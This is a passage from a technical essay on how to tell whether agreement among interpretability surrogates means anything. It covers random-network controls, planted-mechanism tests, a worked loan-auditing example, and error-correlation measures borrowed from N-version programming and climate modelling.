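A control can also fail because of the inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognize the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to recognize, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. When an image contains only one object, a map may have little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. Negative controls for surrogates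 are likewise most useful on inputs where a trained network and a random one should behave differently.

### Dictionaries of random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse dictionaries. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made random versions in several ways, such as redrawing each weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on all versions.

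To score a latent, a language model describes it from examples that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on marked words in new examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, and reconstruction scores were often similar too. In another version, each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. The descriptions then did hardly better than chance, which suggests that a consistent vector for each word is enough to produce latents that are easy to describe.

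One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different words. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, so the random models' latents mostly responded to one word or a few.

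The gap between trained and random versions was wider, however, for the smallest Pythia models. Earlier researchers had also found that description scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and that dictionaries recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because most words and concepts are rare. A random network can preserve this sparsity, and a sparse autoencoder will then find it.

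If a dictionary latent and a linear probe for the same word have nearly the same direction, that direction is present in the layer. But the two should also match in a random transformer, because each word has its own vector there too. A match on a concept that takes many different words to express would be better evidence of learning.

### A trained network with a random surrogate

The opposite experiment keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the surrogate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random starting values. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so the inputs each latent responds to were determined at random. A third let the decoder directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their starting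 directions at 0.8 or higher.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few latents detect a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing latents changes a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If analysts accept surrogates by these scores, a dictionary built around random directions can also pass. But the third version is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, enough for a random direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature. Good scores from the first two versions are harder to dismiss.

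### A chance level for consensus

Whether a consensus looks impressive can depend on the chance level chosen for comparison. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that detect illness in chickens from sound recordings. If barn fans happen to be louder in the recordings of sick birds, several classifiers may learn to rely on the fan noise. Their explanations will then agree, and each will be faithful to its classifier.

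They trained four kinds of neural network. For each network, they marked the most important parts of each recording on a grid of time and frequency. To estimate chance agreement, they shifted each network's marks in time by a random amount and counted how many still coincided. They divided this count by the number that coincided without the shifts. A ratio near 1 means the consensus is no better than chance.

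Suppose that the hum fills one of ten frequency bands throughout a recording and all four networks mark the whole band. They agree on 10% of the grid. If we scattered each network's marks over the grid at random, all four would coincide on only 0.01% of it, so the agreement would seem a thousand times greater than chance. If we instead shift each network's marks independently in time, the band stays where it was, and the ratio of shifted to original agreement is 1. A shift does move a cough, so if all four networks mark a cough that fills a tenth of the recording, the expected ratio is $0.1^{4-1}=0.001$.

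In a test with known answers, Madabushi and colleagues added high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds. The ratio stayed near 1 for 81 of these 121 recordings, so the method caught two-thirds of the artifacts. The ratio also stayed near 1 for 19 of 139 recordings of healthy birds, a false alarm rate of about one in seven. The method would miss a brief artifact such as a click from a sensor, because a shift moves a click just as it moves a cough. It would also reject a real symptom that lasted the whole recording. All four sets of marks came from integrated gradients, so the method can't detect an error that integrated gradients produces for every network.

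The networks here were separate classifiers rather than surrogates of one target, but the same reasoning applies. A chance level has to account for anything that could produce agreement without the mechanism in question. Measuring it with random weights and the real loan applications accounts for patterns in the applications. If the inputs were random too, those patterns would be lost, and almost any agreement would look impressive by comparison.

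### When every surrogate misses the same thing

A negative control can show that surrogates agree on a mechanism that isn't there, but it can't reveal a mechanism they all miss. In the earlier silent-neuron example, all three surrogates wrongly supported the claim that $x_2$ plays no part. Surrogates of random networks with the same shape would almost never support that claim, since any active random neuron gives $x_2$ some weight. With 100 random networks, the p-value would be 0.0099, and the false consensus would look like something the network had learned.

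Detecting this kind of error requires a positive control, a network in which the analysts have planted a known mechanism. The bank could train a copy of its network on data with an extra rule, such as deducting ten points from applicants who have a guarantor but no savings. After confirming by direct tests that the copy follows the rule, the analysts would fit the surrogates and check how many reproduce it. If none do, the absence of such rules from the real network's surrogates is only weak evidence that the network lacks them.

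The two kinds of control together estimate the likelihood ratio of an agreement. If all three surrogates support a claim in 15 of 20 networks that have the mechanism and in 2 of 20 that lack it, the ratio is about 7.5. Both counts already include the effect of any shared assumption, so nobody has to guess how often one affects the result. But with only 20 networks in each group, the estimate is imprecise. A count of 2 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the ratio could be as low as 2 or 3.

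Korznikov and colleagues ran a positive control on dictionaries, using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these sums, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

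All four designs recovered mainly the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. An analyst comparing them would have seen similar scores and no trace of the rare features that all four missed. A score of 71% leaves much unexplained, so this result doesn't show what dictionaries with much better reconstruction would miss.

### A language model with known parts

Artificial activations lack the structure of language. In *Sparse Transformer*, three of the same researchers, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), tried to keep that structure while still knowing the right answer. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories. Each of its five layers contains a block of 8,192 neurons, which keeps only the eight largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. The block's output is therefore the sum of the eight active neurons' known vectors, called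 value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

The design fixes what the units are, but they learn which concepts to respond to during training. Most units seem to have a clear meaning. A language model's descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text about equally well. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

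The researchers then trained a transcoder on the middle layer's block and a sparse autoencoder on that block's output. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, like the block itself. For each true value vector $v_i$, the researchers took the most similar of the learned vectors $r_j$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i,r_j).$$

The transcoder's value vectors scored 0.709 and the autoencoder's decoder directions 0.465. In 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder's directions were better than chance but still far from the true vectors. The transcoder also scored higher than the autoencoder in four other versions.

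| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active latents | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active latents | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active latents | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active latents | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The autoencoder's result is the more surprising of the two, because its main assumption is exactly true here. Every output is a sum of a few fixed directions, and the autoencoder had the right number of latents to represent them. Its reconstruction error was also small, at about 4% on a normalized scale, yet it still didn't find the right directions. Every version of the autoencoder did poorly, so agreement among several of them would not have been very reassuring either.

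The study doesn't measure agreement between the transcoder and the autoencoder, although the testbed is well suited to it. To test directly whether their agreement predicts that a direction is real, someone could count the directions that both methods find and check how many belong to real neurons.

### Do such results carry over to ordinary networks?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina point out that their model is small and that its neurons mostly track surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions. Concepts that involve abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world may be harder to recover. The testbed also resembles one of the methods tested on it, because a transcoder with the TopK rule has the same form as the block it imitates. The transcoder stayed ahead when its sparsity rule differed from the block's, which answers part of this objection. But it still described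 the output as a sum of vectors switched on by the input, which is how the block works.

The details of the planted mechanism can reverse the conclusion. In the experiment with artificial activations, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions when feature frequencies varied and 99.9% when every feature was equally common. Anyone who had run only the equal-frequency version would have concluded that TopK dictionaries can be trusted. Features in real networks probably vary widely in frequency, so the lower figure is the better guide, but real networks may also differ from the artificial data in ways that nobody has thought to test.

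A surrogate's failures on these tests are more likely to carry over to ordinary networks than its successes. If it can't find known directions when its assumptions hold and its settings are right, we have little reason to expect it to do better in a network where neither is certain. A success may depend on those advantages. Both tests planted directions, so they can't show whether directions are the right unit for an ordinary network. A positive control for that would need something like the days of the week arranged on a circle.

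One way to narrow the gap is to make the known network more like an ordinary one. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a block with only 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many are active, to imitate the sparse block. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones, much as neurons in ordinary language models respond to unrelated things. One neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Because the original neurons are known, researchers could fit surrogates to this compressed block and count how many of the original neurons each surrogate recovers. If the transcoder still recovered the most, its advantage would be less likely to come from the form it shares with the sparse block.

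## How can one design a comparison whose agreement would mean something?

Analysts use controls to estimate how often a given set of surrogates is wrong. If the error rate is too high, they need a better comparison. Suppose a regulator asks whether the bank's network uses applicants' ages, $z$, and the surrogates all suggest that it doesn't.

To see what each step of an audit can catch, suppose also that the network does use age, in a way the analysts don't know about:

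$$f=s-30\,z\,t.$$

Here $s$ is a score that depends only on income and is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The feature $z$ is 1 for applicants over 60 and 0 for the rest, and $t$ is 1 for loans of more than 20 years. Among past applicants, one in ten was over 60 and one in five wanted a long loan, but only one in 2,000 fit both descriptions. One hidden neuron carries $s$, and another carries the deduction.

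### Stating the claim

"The network ignores age" could mean either that age has little importance on average or that changing it never changes the score. When Spieker and colleagues shifted features that SHAP or LIME had rated nearly irrelevant, between 26% and 33% of those features still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the set tolerance.

Before fitting anything, the analysts therefore write down the stricter claim that, for any application the bank could receive, changing only the age never changes the score by more than one point. A single application with a larger change would refute this claim.

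This wording also lets the analysts test every surrogate on the same question. They can change the age in the input of a tree or a linear model and compare the two predictions. For a dictionary, they run the network with each age, replace the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, and compare the scores, so they don't have to decide whether any latent should be labeled "age".

### The assumption table

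Next, the analysts list each surrogate's assumptions and mark every column that has only one value.

| Surrogate | Inputs | Unit of analysis | Score needed | Simplicity penalty | Vocabulary of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Past applications | Input features | 95% of variance in the score | Fewest leaves | Effect of changing age |
| Linear model | Past applications | Input features | 95% of variance in the score | Fewest weights | Effect of changing age |
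| Dictionary | Past applications | Directions in a layer | 95% of variance in the activations | Fewest latents | Effect of changing age |
| **Single value?** | Yes | No | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | Yes |

All three scores under "Score needed" are averages over applications with the same 95% threshold, although the entries are worded differently. Each method also picks the surrogate with the fewest parts, whether those parts are leaves, weights or latents.

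On the past applications, income alone explains 99.9% of the variance in the network's score. The simplest acceptable surrogate in each family therefore uses only income, and all three surrogates support the false claim.

### Changing one column at a time

Changing a single column shows whether the agreement depended on it. The analysts first change the inputs by shuffling the ages among the applications, so that 2% of applications now combine an age over 60 with a long loan. Income alone still explains 97.9% of the variance, which is above the threshold, so the simplest surrogates still do not use age.

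The analysts then return to the original applications and raise the threshold for an acceptable surrogate to 99% of the variance in the score. Income alone explains 99.9% there, so again nothing changes. But if they make both changes together, no surrogate that ignores age can explain more than 98.1%, so every acceptable surrogate has to use age. Testing the changes only separately might therefore lead them to conclude wrongly that neither the inputs nor the score was responsible for the agreement.

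Either assumption alone was enough to maintain the agreement, much as either node alone could produce the output in the small network with $A$ and $B$. When changing one column at a time leaves an agreement intact, the analysts should also try changing columns in pairs.

The preference for simplicity is harder to vary, because without it many surrogates pass and the analysts need some way to choose among them.

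### Searching for a dissenting surrogate

One way is to look for the acceptable surrogate that contradicts the claim most strongly. With $R_\theta$ as the Rashomon set, the analysts look for

$$\max_{e\in R_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big|e(x_{z=1})-e(x_{z=0})\big|,$$

which is the largest average effect of age in any surrogate that is faithful enough. Here $x_{z=1}$ is an application with the age set above 60, and $x_{z=0}$ is the same application with a lower age.

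In the linear model, giving age a weight of $w$ adds about $0.1\times0.9\times w^2$ to the squared error. The 95% bar allows a squared error of about 41.7, so $w$ can be anywhere from $-21$ to $21$. An acceptable linear model could therefore take 21 points from everyone over 60 or give them 21 extra points. A 99% bar would still allow 9 points, and a 99.9% bar about 2.

So the evidence didn't favor the claim. The surrogates agreed because each method chose the simplest option. A search through larger trees would also find one that subtracts 30 points only from older applicants with long loans, and that tree is more faithful to the network than the surrogates that support the claim.

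If a family is too large to search by hand, the analysts can add a term to the fitting loss that rewards using age, then refit. If a thorough search finds no faithful surrogate that contradicts the claim, that is good evidence that every faithful surrogate in the family supports it. A search that stops early gives much weaker evidence.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used very small networks so that they could do this kind of search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and looked for ways to interpret each one as a series of logic gates. Many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and both matched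 it perfectly.

Larger networks may contain even more of these alternatives, but nobody can list them all. Finding one that conflicts with the claim therefore gives the analysts a rival account to test, but doesn't prove the claim false.

### Testing the rivals on the network

The surrogates that agreed and the two dissenters make different predictions about what happens when an applicant's age changes from 45 to 65.

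| Loan | Surrogates that agreed | Dissenting linear model | Dissenting tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | −21 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0 | −21 | −30 | −30 |

Running the network on an application for a long loan refutes the claim, and running it on an application for a short loan refutes the dissenting linear model. These inputs meet Schupbach's criterion because rival explanations predict different results for them. In general, the analysts should pick the inputs where the predictions differ most, but only from applications the bank could receive. Spieker and colleagues warn that shifting features can produce unrealistic inputs.

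For a claim this simple, the analysts could have started by testing the network itself. If they had raised the age on a hundred past applications, about twenty would have been for long loans, and the deduction would have shown up immediately. Searching for a surrogate that disagrees is more useful when random changes seldom trigger the effect, for example if the deduction required a rare combination of six features. It also helps with claims about what happens inside a network, where there are far more possible interventions than anyone can try.

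### Why richer questions help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general reason for asking about more kinds of input and intervention. Suppose there are three exact accounts of the loan network. In the first, the score depends on income alone. In the second, everyone over 60 also loses 30 points. In the third, only people over 60 with long loans lose those points. If the analysts ask only about younger applicants, all three accounts give the correct answer every time. Asking about older applicants with short loans rules out the second account, and asking about older applicants with long loans rules out the first.

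Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of explanations that answer every question in $\mu$ exactly. If $\mu'$ contains all of those questions and possibly more, then

$$Z(\mu')\subseteq Z(\mu).$$

An explanation that answers every question on a list also answers every question on a shorter version of that list, so removing questions can add exact explanations but can't rule any out. If analysts drop awkward questions until one explanation seems to fit, that explanation is no more certain than before.

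The result assumes that at least one explanation is exact. Real surrogates are approximate, and analysts judge them by average error, so adding questions can make the comparison worse. Suppose a surrogate gets 10 out of 100 questions wrong. If the analysts add 900 easy questions that it gets right, its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it may now pass. Extra questions help when the remaining surrogates answer them differently.

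*Dead Salmons* acknowledges that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations, and that covering a wide range of questions takes more data. Until the analysts find questions that separate them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. The bank would have to tell the regulator that its surrogates can't yet show whether age matters.

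### Comparing explanations without naming their parts

The age claim was easy to translate because age is an input. But two dictionaries may seem to describe the same internal computation when there is no obvious test that applies to both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm.

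Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. It then checks whether one variant is more similar to another variant of its own network than to a variant of the other network. Similarity here means how accurately a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If both networks use the same algorithm, a variant's own relatives should be closer only about half the time. With $q$ as the share of comparisons in which they are closer, the score is

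$$1-|2q-1|,$$

which is 1 when the networks can't be told apart and 0 when a variant is always closer to its own relatives.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves but 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

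Sun and Toneva then turned to ordinary language models and indirect object identification, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

The method compares networks rather than surrogates, but analysts could adapt it by replacing the loan network's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and comparing the two modified networks. A high score would suggest that both dictionaries preserve the same computation, but it would not show whether that computation uses age.

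The method also adds its own assumptions to the assumption table. It compares activations through linear maps, which may miss curved structures. Making variants of an ordinary model requires already knowing which parts are irrelevant, so a mistake in identifying the circuit carries over to the variants. The answer also depends on the level of detail, which can range from counting only networks with identical weights as equivalent to counting all networks with the same outputs as equivalent.

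### Measuring dependence through shared errors

Two surrogates can differ in every column and still make the same mistakes. The analysts can measure this directly, because they can run the network and see where each surrogate is wrong. If two surrogates are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the test inputs, and both are wrong on a share $p_{12}$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\phi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

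If two surrogates are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of inputs. If both are wrong on 8.2%, the correlation between their errors is $\phi=0.8$.

The average correlation $\rho$ between pairs gives a rough effective number of methods:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of independent methods, $n_{\text{eff}}$, comes from averaging numerical errors. The average of $n$ independent errors with equal variance has $1/n$ of the variance of a single error. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the fraction is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, the same as for $n_{\text{eff}}=n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent errors. Three methods with an error correlation of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.15 independent methods, while three with a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5. Adding more methods with a correlation of 0.8 can never raise the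 number above $1/0.8=1.25$.

In the loan example, a surrogate counts as wrong when it misses the network's score by more than 15 points. The original tree, linear model and dictionary are wrong on exactly the same applications, those from older people who want long loans. Their error correlation is 1, so they count as one method.

The formula only summarizes errors in predictions, and two surrogates could predict well but support the same false claim. Measuring how often they support false claims together requires controls. The shared errors are also rare, and none will appear if the test sample contains no older applicant with a long loan.

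### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Analysts follow the same principle when they test each surrogate on a separate sample before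 accepting it.

The programs then ran on a million inputs. All of them were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

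The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university doesn't explain them. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake. Surrogates could have the same trouble with a part of the network that is hard to describe in any simple form, and having different teams fit them would not help.

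In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. They varied the coding tool, the language model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

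Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A vote removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not a mistake that two of the three share. Agreement between surrogates with correlated errors can be useful in the same limited way, since it rules out some errors peculiar to one family.

Dependence between very reliable methods is hard to measure. If two surrogates are each wrong on one input in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one input in 100 million, on average. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures are this rare.

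### Climate models with shared ancestors

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models as if the models were independent. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall they produce. They found close similarities between models from the same institution, models that share an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in a second paper called *Climate model genealogy*, found that the next generation was more faithful to observations but still not independent, since it had strong ties to its predecessors and some models exchanged ideas and code.

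One remedy is to give less weight to a model with close relatives. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between models $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, a simple weight is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}S_{ij}}.$$

Three identical models each get a weight of one third, so together they count as one. If every pair of $n$ models has similarity $\rho$, the weights add up to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which is the effective number of methods.

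Climate scientists have to be careful with such weights, since models may be similar simply because they are right. Two perfect models would look like copies, and each would lose half its weight. The bank's analysts can avoid this problem by using the correlation between errors instead of the similarity between outputs. They should still record which surrogates were built from others, such as a tree fitted on a dictionary's latents, because a shared origin can cause errors that no test input reveals.

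### Limits of the audit

The table contains only assumptions that someone has thought of. The biologists who modeled group selection, for example, didn't notice their shared assumptions until Wade compared their models. If the surrogates' errors are still highly correlated after the analysts have varied every column, the surrogates probably share something that isn't in the table.

Surrogates from every family must also be readable by people. *Dead Salmons* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. If the network depends on hundreds of small interactions, all readable surrogates will leave most of them out. The analysts can partly check for this by fitting a surrogate that nobody intends to read, such as a sum of thousands of trees, once with age and once without. If it predicts the network's output clearly better with age,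 the network probably uses age in some way, even if no readable surrogate shows how.

Computation also limits the audit. Two options for each of the five columns give 32 combinations, and each requires fitting all three surrogates. The original comparison and the five single changes need only six combinations, and adding every pair of changes brings the total to 16. The analysts can also save work by reusing stored activations and starting with the columns most likely to matter for the claim. For a claim that something is absent, those are usually the inputs and the score.

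When surrogates agree, it helps that they differ in every column, because none of the listed assumptions is then common to all of them. Some researchers would object that changing several columns together makes the results hard to compare, and this is a problem if the surrogates disagree. If a tree fitted on past applications disagrees with a dictionary fitted on new ones, the cause could be the form, the data, the unit or the score. The analysts could therefore begin with surrogates that differ in as many columns as possible, and change one column at a time only if those disagree. The surrogates must still answer the same question, so the wording of the claim comes first.

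### What disagreement teaches

A disagreement may mean that one surrogate is wrong, but it can also come from the explanation method. Spieker and colleagues looked at pairs of models for which SHAP named different top features. If the difference were real, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. This failed in 76% of cases on the housing data and 66% on the wine data, about the rate expected by chance. Analysts should therefore check a disagreement on the network before they explain it.

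Real disagreements can show where the network does something that one family can't express. If the analysts fit a linear model and a large tree to the applications with shuffled ages, the linear model subtracts 6 points for everyone over 60. The tree subtracts 30 points for those over 60 with long loans and nothing for the other older applicants. One in five older applicants has a long loan in the shuffled data, so both models give the correct average effect of 6 points. Their differences on individual applicants lead the analysts to the interaction between age and loan length.

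Disagreement can also expose a shared assumption, as one-hot attention did in the bracket experiments by Friedman and colleagues.
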